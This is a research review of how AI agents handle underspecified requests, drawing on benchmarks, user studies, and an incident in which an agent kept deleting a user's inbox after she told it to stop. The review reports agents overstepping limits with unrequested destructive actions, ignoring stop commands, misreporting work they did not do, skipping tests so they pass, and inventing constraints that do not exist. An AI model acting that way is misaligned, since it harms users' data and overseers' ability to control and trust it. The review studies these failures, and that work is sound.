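The experiment covered five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, OpenClaw, NanoBot and NullClaw). Every version was run three times in each of the 20 pairings, for a total of 20,160 runs.

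| What was unclear | Task completed | Constraints kept | Both | Agent asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
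| Constraint, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, while unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with the full request, but every completed run broke at least one rule.

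When context was unclear, agents mostly searched. They used about 66,600 more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per run than with complete requests, probably because they were finding and comparing possible sources. They still completed far fewer tasks.

The finished work may show no trace of a violation. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs 12 times, using two harnesses and either complete or ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were identical to the last byte, but the agent had broken the access rules in five of the runs. In one of those runs, it had opened a file of security data that contained secrets.

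### Agents ask about goals more than limits

Agents asked the user a question in 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal, but in only 4.9% of those with missing constraints. Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task.

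With this adjustment, the share of runs that completed the task and kept the constraints rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. Compliance in the missing-constraint runs rises from 4.7% to 9.4%. Clarifying questions would therefore have led to many more completed tasks but prevented few violations.

Asking about constraints could still have helped. Runs in which agents asked would have succeeded about 65% of the time with a full answer. This estimate is low because agents rarely asked. If they had asked in every run, the same method would give 76.5%, the success rate for complete requests, but agents would have interrupted every user.

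Even this may be too generous, because the method assumes that the user replies with everything the agent needs and that the agent hasn't broken a rule before asking. For example, an agent that asks about deleting emails after it has emptied the inbox has asked too late.

How often an agent asked also depended on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, agents in NullClaw asked in an average of 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. When constraints were missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 25.7% of its NullClaw runs and none of its OpenClaw runs.

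Agents do better when questioning people is part of the job. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), agents build systems for an organisation and can question the people involved, though doing so lowers their score. Withholding the constraints lowered the three leading models' scores by an average of 0.28, from 0.73–0.82 to 0.39–0.62. Part of that drop was the penalty for asking more questions, which rose from 3.9–7.0 per task to 11.3–13.0. Their systems still achieved 63–80% of a reference solution's improvement, down from 81–90%.

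Weaker models coped less well. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 0.51 to 0.15. FDE-Gym has only 20 tasks, and an agent that questions a client before building a system may not question someone who wants their inbox cleared. Even so, how rarely models asked questions in AM-Bench doesn't seem to reflect a fixed limit on what they can do.

### Rules the agent could not have known

Huang and colleagues hold agents to constraints missing from the request. This may seem unfair, because an agent cannot be blamed for breaking a rule it had no way to discover.

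In one of their tasks, the agent has to find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids opening certain protected files, and the tool descriptions include warnings that these files expose account details and credentials and aren't needed. The missing-constraint version removes the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which describes the protected files.

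An agent that opens the files is doing what it was told. The instructions for writing the missing-constraint versions allowed hints like this one, so other tasks may contain them too. A request that didn't mention the files might have led to fewer violations. The 4.7% compliance figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents respect an unstated limit in everyday use.

The result still has value despite this objection, because compliance measures what happened to the user, whoever was at fault. If the agent deletes a letter that the user needs in court, the user loses it even if the agent couldn't have known about the case. The agents also didn't need the protected files, since they could finish the same tasks without them when the request was complete.

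The ambiguous versions are a fairer test of judgment because they keep some form of the restriction. In the meeting task, for example, the request still forbids retrieving anything clearly secret, but the agent must decide whether it needs one of the files. Across all tasks, agents kept the constraints in 46.6% of these runs, which is far better than 4.7% but still less than half.

### Limits an agent can find

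*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) avoids the problem of undiscoverable rules by leaving clues in its 205 scenarios, which are set on a simulated iPhone. Each request sounds simple, but the agent can find out more by looking around. For example, a user might ask it to delete old documents to free up space without saying that it should spare active projects and files with no backup. An agent that checks the backups first can work this out.

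GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. GPT-5 did so in 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%. Many failures were partial, and GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each scenario. But partial success may not help the user much if the agent misses an important requirement, such as one about backups.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Because some model passed each scenario, the clues in each must have been sufficient. But the selection also removed every scenario that all the leading models passed, so 48.3% isn't the success rate to expect from ordinary requests.

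Only about half of the scenarios are mainly about harm or privacy. Others concern steps the user would expect but didn't mention. In one, two colleagues want to share a pair of earbuds, and the agent has to notice that each will hear only half of the sound unless the agent changes a setting. In the 56 scenarios about irreversible or otherwise severe harm, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 50.0%.

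The agents could not ask questions, so they had to find the constraints themselves. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met some requirements but missed others that it could have discovered. Some agents acted without looking for relevant information, such as a calendar conflict. Others turned on a feature without the settings it depended on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary.

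These models are now several releases old. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tested newer ones on a related skill, acting on a problem that nobody has pointed out. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.1% of cases and did just as well without being told the question as with it. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in only 22.0%, even though it was second best at working out the facts. However, this skill is closer to filling in a missing goal than to respecting a limit the user hasn't stated. An agent that readily takes on unstated problems might also be more likely to do things the user didn't want, such as cancelling 40 newsletters.

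Models that look for unstated limits can also infer ones that don't exist. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) is named after a question that spread online in February 2026 about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. The study tested ten models on 100 pairs of scenarios, with a small edit removing the hidden constraint from one scenario in each pair. The models acted as though the removed constraint still applied in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. An agent with this tendency might refuse to archive any email from a law firm, even marketing.

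### Guessing what the user meant

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a belief many users seem to hold, that an agent will stop before doing anything serious. Its test set, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task from DevOps (releasing software and keeping it running), such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. Each kind has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly the request states the action, how precisely it names the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

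Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4 in the OpenCode harness. They also tested the first two in their own companies' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, for five setups in total. All five ran without approval prompts. An agent "overstepped" if it changed the wrong thing, did more than the task required, or both.

Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the setup. In many runs the agent took no action, but when it did act, it overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. DeepSeek-V4 overstepped in the highest share of all runs because it acted in 83% of them, although its individual actions were no more likely to overstep than those of the other setups.

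The potential damage barely affected whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or live system. The belief that an agent will stop before it does anything serious was wrong for these agents. They might have responded more to clearer signs of danger, since Ji and colleagues changed only the wording of the request, and two of the three models were small. An approval prompt would also have stopped some of these actions.

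Naming the target precisely made the biggest difference. When the request named exactly one object, 67.9% of the actions were correct and went no further than necessary. The figure was 8.6% for the vaguest requests, such as "the old one" when several things fitted. Agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they could see and acted on it.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not as the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a vague target leads to an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, while a warning that the system is live does not. This may also explain why agents in AM-Bench asked about missing goals much more often than about missing constraints.

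How often agents asked varied between models and harnesses here too. Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs in both of its harnesses, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do.

The harm from the same kind of vague request also varied by setting. Agents went further than they should have in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs when the task concerned a single object, such as a file or a branch. The figures were 59.8% and 77.2% for shared systems that direct traffic or monitor equipment, because a change there affects far more than the thing the user named. For the same reason, a filter that deletes future mail is riskier than deleting one message.

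### Well-sourced answers to a different question

An agent can also go wrong without changing anything. Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at what real users left out. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked one of these agents their own questions and rewrote any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first did not. In 45% of those 176 cases, the first question had lacked limits on its scope, such as a time, place or population, and in 37% it had lacked a precise technical term.

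These figures come from just three people and only from questions they had to rewrite. They show what people add after a disappointing answer, but not whether they first left it out because they expected the agent to know it or because they hadn't thought of it.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets and gave the edited questions to DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. One question asked about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the user needed fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

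In the test set that this question came from, removing the scope lowered DR Tulu's average score from 0.79 to 0.62, and removing scope, terminology and preferences together lowered it to 0.29. Without these constraints, the reports answered a different question. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported the report's claims did not change significantly.

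The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When only the scope was missing, they asked the user for it in at most 1.7% of runs on any of the test sets. GPT-5.4 asked more often when all three kinds of information were missing, in 12.6% to 18.1% of runs. Some agents stated an assumption and carried on, but their answers often lost more quality than those of agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues think this may be because agents notice only the worst gaps.

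### Good guesses that may not last

Models fill many gaps correctly, which gives users a good reason to leave things out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that stated only some of these requirements and checked whether GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met the others.

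In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models were best at guessing requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, where the share was 70.7%. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather, it was 22.9%. Many limits on agents also apply only in certain circumstances. For example, "Don't delete anything from my lawyer" matters only when the agent comes across a message from the lawyer.

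The guesses were also unstable. Models' performance varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another on unstated requirements as on stated ones. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write easy-to-skim answers unless the prompt asked for them.

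A user who has noticed that the agent always archives and never deletes has no reason to write this down, and an update could change the behavior without warning.

Adding a constraint to a prompt can also make a model more likely to miss another one. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Users therefore have a reason to leave out minor constraints besides the effort of typing them. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and they were mostly writing text rather than using tools, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

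### A limit that was stated and then lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, gave OpenClaw access to her inbox. In the account that Willison (2026) reproduces, she told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction when it summarised the session. It then began deleting her mail.

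Her screenshots show the agent planning to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Over three minutes, she told it not to do that, then to stop, then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

Yue had told the agent to wait, so no mistaken theory had led her to leave anything out. But after compaction, the agent was apparently in the same position as if she had never told it. She may also have trusted the instruction too much because it had worked in the test inbox, where compaction had never occurred.

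Yue's own explanation may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suggested the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something. The loss of her first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages telling it to stop.

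Accounts differ on how much mail was lost. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails.

Researchers have since found that compaction often drops this kind of instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) opens with an almost identical example, in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and then wait. The summary leaves out the instruction to wait and describes the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

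*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines real coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In a separate test with three rules, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. But task scores barely changed when the researchers forced models with very long memories to compact earlier, so a test that measures only completion could easily miss the loss.

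## Why mistaken theories survive use

Like a test that measures only completion, a user can miss that an agent has lost an instruction. For example, a user who believes that their agent can only archive email has little reason to look beyond a tidy inbox and check whether the agent permanently deleted anything.

Use corrects a belief like this through a feedback loop. The agent acts, and the user sees some of the result, decides what caused it, and may change their mind about the agent. Their resulting belief shapes their next request. The inbox user would have to notice that some messages are missing, realise that the agent deleted them, and conclude that it could happen again. If any of these steps fails, the user won't mention deletion in the next request either.

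The loop can be slow even when every step works, because users can't learn from a violation until one happens. Suppose the agent permanently deletes something important in 1% of sessions. That is four times the risk at which stating the constraint became worth the effort in the earlier inbox example. Yet about 60% of users would complete 50 sessions without a violation. If users noticed only half of the violations, about 78% would notice none, and their experience would seem to confirm that the agent never deletes.

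### Violations that users don't see

*Babysitting AI Agents* provides the most detailed evidence on what users notice. Its subject is "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations. An agent that changes files outside the task counts, but one that simply can't solve a coding problem doesn't. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI model found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, and sorted the 6,623 failures in them into 23 categories, which the researchers had arranged in seven groups:

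| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports work that it didn't do |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It does something drastic without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It flatters the user or sounds too certain |
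| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names to an outsider |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It makes failing tests "pass" by skipping them |

The shares are based on complaints, mostly from communities of programmers. They leave out failures that users didn't notice, so they don't show how often agents fail.

In July and August 2026, the researchers showed short scenarios based on these posts to 73 experienced users of agents. Each person judged five categories of failure, rating from 1 to 5 how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. People generally thought the more serious failures would be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. Bypassing a security control, for example, had an average severity of 4.24 and was among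 the failures that people expected to miss.

Another failure that people rated as serious but hard to notice was taking a consequential action without asking. Noticing such an action would disprove the theory that an agent asks before doing anything serious, so that theory may be especially difficult to correct. But people were rating scenarios, and nobody tested whether they would notice the failures in practice. They may also have rated some failures as more serious because those failures sounded hard to detect.

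Users may not remember the failures they do notice. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to describe an AI failure they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. The researchers attribute this to poor recall. However, they asked each person for only one example, and most people would probably choose something more dramatic than flattery.

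Handing work to an agent can also make the results harder to check. In the *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) experiment, people who used a coding agent did better on their first task but understood the resulting code less well. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less.

### When the agent's own account is wrong

Users who can't check everything often rely on the agent's summary of what it did. In the Reddit data, false claims about the agent's own actions made up 10.3% of all reported failures. False claims about its surroundings, such as whether a file existed, made up another 3.2%, those about its tools 3.1%, and those about sources 0.8%. One user later found that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported otherwise.

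Another user's agent said it couldn't email anyone, even though it was connected to Gmail. The 73 experienced users rated this kind of mistake as minor, with an average severity of 1.83, perhaps because they pictured an agent failing to do something useful. But it could also lead a user to leave out a constraint, since someone who hears that the agent can't send email has no reason to tell it not to.

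In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions, some of them collected by Baumann and colleagues. They used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. In about a quarter of those cases, or 6% of all episodes, it had also broken a constraint that the programmer had stated.

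These are only the false reports that programmers caught. A programmer can often catch one by running the code, but an inbox user who reads "I archived 300 old messages" would have to search the archive to discover that the agent had deleted some of them.

### Approving what they wouldn't have written

Users may also see a violation and accept it. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 US adults to write a message in one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work. Participants then read an agent's draft of the same message and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers waited until after this choice to point out the sensitive details in the agent's draft and ask how harmful disclosing each one would be.

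On average, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful to disclose, while the drafts they chose disclosed 55.0%. The 55.0% includes "both are good" responses as acceptance of the agent's draft, since a user with no objection would probably let the agent send it. If only a clear preference for the agent's draft counts, the rate is 38.4%, still more than double the rate for people's own drafts.

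The researchers picked these drafts because they leaked every sensitive detail, so the results don't show how often agents leak. The models that wrote them are also old now. But the experiment shows that people can apply a limit in their own writing and then fail to enforce it when they review an agent's draft.

Participants often chose between drafts on qualities other than privacy. Sixty-four accepted the agent's draft, often because it was more detailed, and recognised the harm only when the researchers pointed it out. Another 38 kept their own draft for reasons unrelated to privacy, often because it sounded more like them. They avoided a leak without noticing that the agent's draft would have caused one. Only 85 people rejected the agent's draft and mentioned privacy as a reason.

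Pointing out the leak did change some people's opinion of the agent. Among the 85 who had objected on privacy grounds, median trust fell from 5 to 2 on a 7-point scale. Among the 64 who had overlooked the harm, it fell only from 6 to 5. Another 58 people accepted the agent's draft and saw no harm in it even then. By their own standards, the agent hadn't broken any limit, and their trust stayed at 6.

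Participants in this study reviewed a single draft, while users of agents may face a long series of permission requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

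Even an attentive user may learn little from a permission request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the request gave them too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request might show the command "python3 setup.py" but not what the script will do to the user's files, so someone who approves it doesn't find out whether the agent deletes any.

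### Trust that carries over

A user who notices a problem still has to work out why it happened. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from the session logs in 26.85% of the episodes they studied, and in about 48% of those involving false reports. Users know more about their projects than the researchers did, but they can easily blame the wrong thing, as some first-time users of agents did when they suspected their computer's security settings.

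Even when people know exactly what went wrong, they may change their minds too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which the feedback was about as clear as it could be. 240 US adults worked with a simulated AI on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors (where the AI was right 30% of the time), planning a day's travel (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%).

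Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200. In every round, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system's performance on one task can be a clue to its general quality. But the clue was misleading here because an AI that had just scored 90% on pictures was bound to do worse on whatever came next.

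Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For this experiment, the rule says that the estimate should change after round *t* by

(*outcome* − *current estimate*) / (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number *n* represents how firmly the person held their initial belief, as if it rested on *n* earlier observations. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 60% and an *n* of 9, and the AI gets the first question wrong. The estimate should change by (0 − 60) / (9 + 1), a drop of 6 points to 54%. A typical participant would lower it by only about 3 points, to 57%.

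Biswas and colleagues asked participants beforehand how a right or wrong answer would affect their estimate, and used the responses to calculate *n*. Participants changed their minds less than their predictions implied.

These beliefs also affected what people delegated. When someone's estimate was 10 points higher, the odds that they would let the AI answer were roughly 17% to 20% higher. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those more confident in their own ability delegated less.

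The experiment measured whether people expected the AI's answers to be correct, not whether they expected it to keep limits set by the user, so it doesn't show how people learn about compliance. They may well learn about it more slowly, because nobody shows an inbox user the correct result after each session. An agent can also complete a task while breaking its constraints, so a series of good slides may lead a user to trust it with their inbox even though the slides are no evidence of what it would delete.

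This kind of inference works better for people than for AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites research in which participants used performance on one task to predict performance on another. They predicted well for humans but poorly for language models. In an example from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), a model calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but users may still assume that an agent's abilities are related in the same way as a person's.

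*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* also found that people expect a model to make the choices they would make themselves. A user who would never delete a letter from their lawyer may therefore expect an agent not to delete one either. Each session without a deletion would then seem to confirm that the agent shares the user's judgment.

### Theories that go out of date

A theory that was once correct can become wrong when the agent changes. In the Reddit data, adherence failures, such as ignoring an instruction, fell from 31.43% of reported failures in January 2025 to 20.65% in June 2026. Agents may have become better at following instructions. If so, a user who decided in early 2025 that agents ignore instructions may still be leaving out limits that a current agent would follow.

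However, these figures are shares of complaints. If 31 out of 100 complaints are about adherence and people then make 50 more about other things, the share falls from 31% to about 21%, even though agents ignore instructions as often as before. Something like this may have happened, because the share of complaints about agents that waste resources or run on without progress rose over the same period. The researchers suggest that better instruction-following led people to delegate larger tasks, which gave agents more opportunity to waste resources.

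Tang and colleagues found a different trend in coding sessions from February 2025 to April 2026. Programmers objected less often per message over time, but a growing share of their objections concerned broken constraints and false reports. The two studies group failures differently, and people may post about one kind of problem while correcting another in their own sessions. We can't tell from either trend in shares whether agents now break constraints less often.

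Users' own experience may not correct a mistaken theory either. Someone who stopped writing "don't delete anything" because an old agent ignored it won't discover that the new one follows it. If a user always includes the instruction, they won't discover whether the agent would have deleted anything without it.

### Signs that users do learn

Users do learn some things from experience. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice on a 5-point scale than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They also considered it less serious and were more willing to delegate again.

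Some participants had changed how they gave instructions. After an agent went beyond a small fix, one began to state the limits of each task and to check every change before saving it. Changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy, at 36% of those participants described. Experience can therefore lead people to state a limit they previously left out. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so the reported failures may have been easier to notice.

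People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's data on Claude Code, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. But the more experienced users approve fewer actions individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises with experience.

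Experienced users may have learned when to step in. But people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent, which would leave the more satisfied users in the data. Users who interrupt more often may also still miss the failures that matter most.

When one coding session on a project included a breakdown, the next session had a 51.9% chance of including one too, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Programmers may not have learned how to prevent breakdowns, although some projects are probably harder than others.

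People who keep using a system after it fails may still have learned something from the failure. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Even serious errors didn't change how people used chatbots if they felt that chatbots made them more capable overall. One medical student laughed off a made-up figure in investment advice because he had never expected the chatbot to be reliable. A business owner's chatbot repeatedly assured her that an investor presentation was nearly finished, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, but that doesn't show whether she would believe such a promise again.

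Ordinary use also doesn't show people what a different agent would have done with the same request. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, let 16 users of coding agents make this comparison. Each participant supplied a recording of one of their sessions and predicted how three agents would rank on it. A simulated version of the participant then worked with each agent for up to three turns, and the participant ranked the results without knowing which agent was which.

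Fourteen of the 16 participants ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and ten chose a different winner. With random guesses, about 13 would have had a different ranking and about 11 a different winner. Their experience with agents therefore seems to have helped them little in predicting which one would suit their work, though the sample was small and such short replays may have been a poor test. Fifteen said they had learned something new about the agents, most often that a smaller and cheaper model would have been good enough.

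## How an agent can detect a mistaken theory or a missing constraint

Users often get no sign that their theory of an agent is wrong, but the agent may have information that could reveal the mistake. It receives every request, and its harness has a record of its tools and permissions. It could use these to infer what the user believes about it or, as a separate task, to find what the request lacks. For example, a user who types "clear out my inbox, I can always get things back from the archive" seems to believe that the agent only archives. Without the second clause, the request wouldn't reveal any belief, but it would still set no limit on deletion.

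### Misconceptions in chat logs

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for mistaken beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot's configuration is public, so they knew it couldn't open web pages, run code, make images or remember earlier conversations. A prompt that relied on one of these features suggested that the user wrongly believed the chatbot had it.

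They started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. AI models picked out possible cases, and a researcher read each one. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, they had 754 candidates, of which 450 showed at least one of eight potential misconceptions:

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|
| It can read a web page | 221 |
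| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 |
| It can run code | 84 |
| It can produce images, sound or video | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | 8 |
| It can use the user's own computer | 7 |
| It knows about software newer than its training data | 6 |
| It obeys commands such as "clear" | 5 |

These counts don't show how common each belief is, because the AI models may have missed cases and some beliefs are easier to see than others. All eight users in the memory row, for example, mentioned an earlier conversation. Someone who relied on the chatbot's memory without saying so would have left something out, and their prompt would have looked normal.

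The chatbot often failed to correct these users. Sometimes it refused, added a caveat or offered something else, such as a script in place of a calculation. Other times it attempted the task without mentioning its limits, or falsely claimed to have done it. When one user asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, it replied that it had set one. Another user explained that their laptop had died during an earlier conversation, and the chatbot offered to continue that conversation.

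Only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal, though the researchers searched for set phrases and would have missed subtler corrections. The share was 62.9% for requests for images and similar output, but 25.3% for requests to read web pages, which a chatbot can more easily appear to have done. Requests to read a web page came from 144 internet addresses, 18% of which appeared in more than one such conversation. No address appeared in more than one conversation requesting images. Visible failures may have corrected people's belief that the chatbot could produce images, but people whose requests failed may also have stopped using it.

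Many current products can do everything in the table, so the same prompts might now be sensible. An agent looking for misconceptions would have to compare each prompt with its own current tools and settings. It can also be wrong about those, like the agent that was connected to Gmail but told its user it couldn't send email.

### Why one prompt is weak evidence

O'Brien and colleagues call these misconceptions "potential" because people sometimes test a chatbot with a request they expect to fail, or paste in a homework question without thinking about what it can do. The researchers also dropped categories in which they couldn't tell a mistaken belief from loose wording. For example, a user who asks whether a program "works" might expect the chatbot to run it, or might only want it to read the code.

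Their method mostly finds people who think the system can do more than it can. But users often omit a constraint because they think the system can do less than it can. For example, an inbox user who thinks the agent can't permanently delete mail doesn't ask for anything impossible, so the request contains nothing to flag.

Silence about deletion is weak evidence because so many people are silent for other reasons. Suppose 30% of users think the agent can't permanently delete mail, and 90% of them don't mention deletion. Of those who know that it can, 60% don't mention deletion either, perhaps because they are in a hurry. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent user holds the mistaken belief is

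(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

Silence raises the probability that a user is mistaken only from 30% to 39%, so an agent that corrected every silent user would be telling most of them something they already knew. A direct remark is much stronger evidence. If 10% of the mistaken users and 0.1% of the others ask "it'll all still be in the archive, right?", a user who asks is mistaken with a probability of about 98%.

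These numbers are invented, but they suggest why watching a user for longer may not help much. A person who habitually writes short requests will never mention deletion, whatever they believe.

### Looking for another action that fits

The agent doesn't need to know why a constraint is missing to notice that a request leaves several actions open. She and colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It skips actions that only read information and puts the others through three checks:

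1. Does the tool suit the step the agent is working on? Sending Daniel money fails this check if the user wanted to request money from him.
2. Can the program trace each detail to the request or to an earlier result? A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850. The text of an email is exempt, because the agent is supposed to write it.
3. Is this the only action that fits? An AI model looks for alternatives without seeing which action the agent chose, so that it doesn't just justify that choice.

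If an action fails any check, the program blocks it and the agent can ask the user. For "clear out my inbox", permanent deletion would probably pass the first two checks but fail the third, because archiving also fits the request.

She and her colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 AI models. In 148 runs where an agent had acted without enough support, mostly on underspecified requests, ProvenanceGuard missed an average of 2.1%, while an AI model that simply judged each action missed 44.3%. On a more varied set of 62 runs, the figures were 18.7% and 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard wrongly stopped 14.5% of acceptable runs, compared with 10.9% for the simpler method, but there were only 34 such runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

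An action can pass all three checks and still break an unstated constraint. The instruction "Permanently delete everything from Acme" allows only one action, even if one of Acme's emails is evidence in the user's court case. ProvenanceGuard also skips read-only actions, so it wouldn't have stopped the agents in AM-Bench from opening protected files.

*CONTRA* (2026), a method for programming tasks, applies a similar idea to questions. It generates many and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. In the inbox example, "Should I delete or archive?" would qualify, but "Which folder should I start with?" would not if the order doesn't affect the result.

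### When a question is worth the interruption

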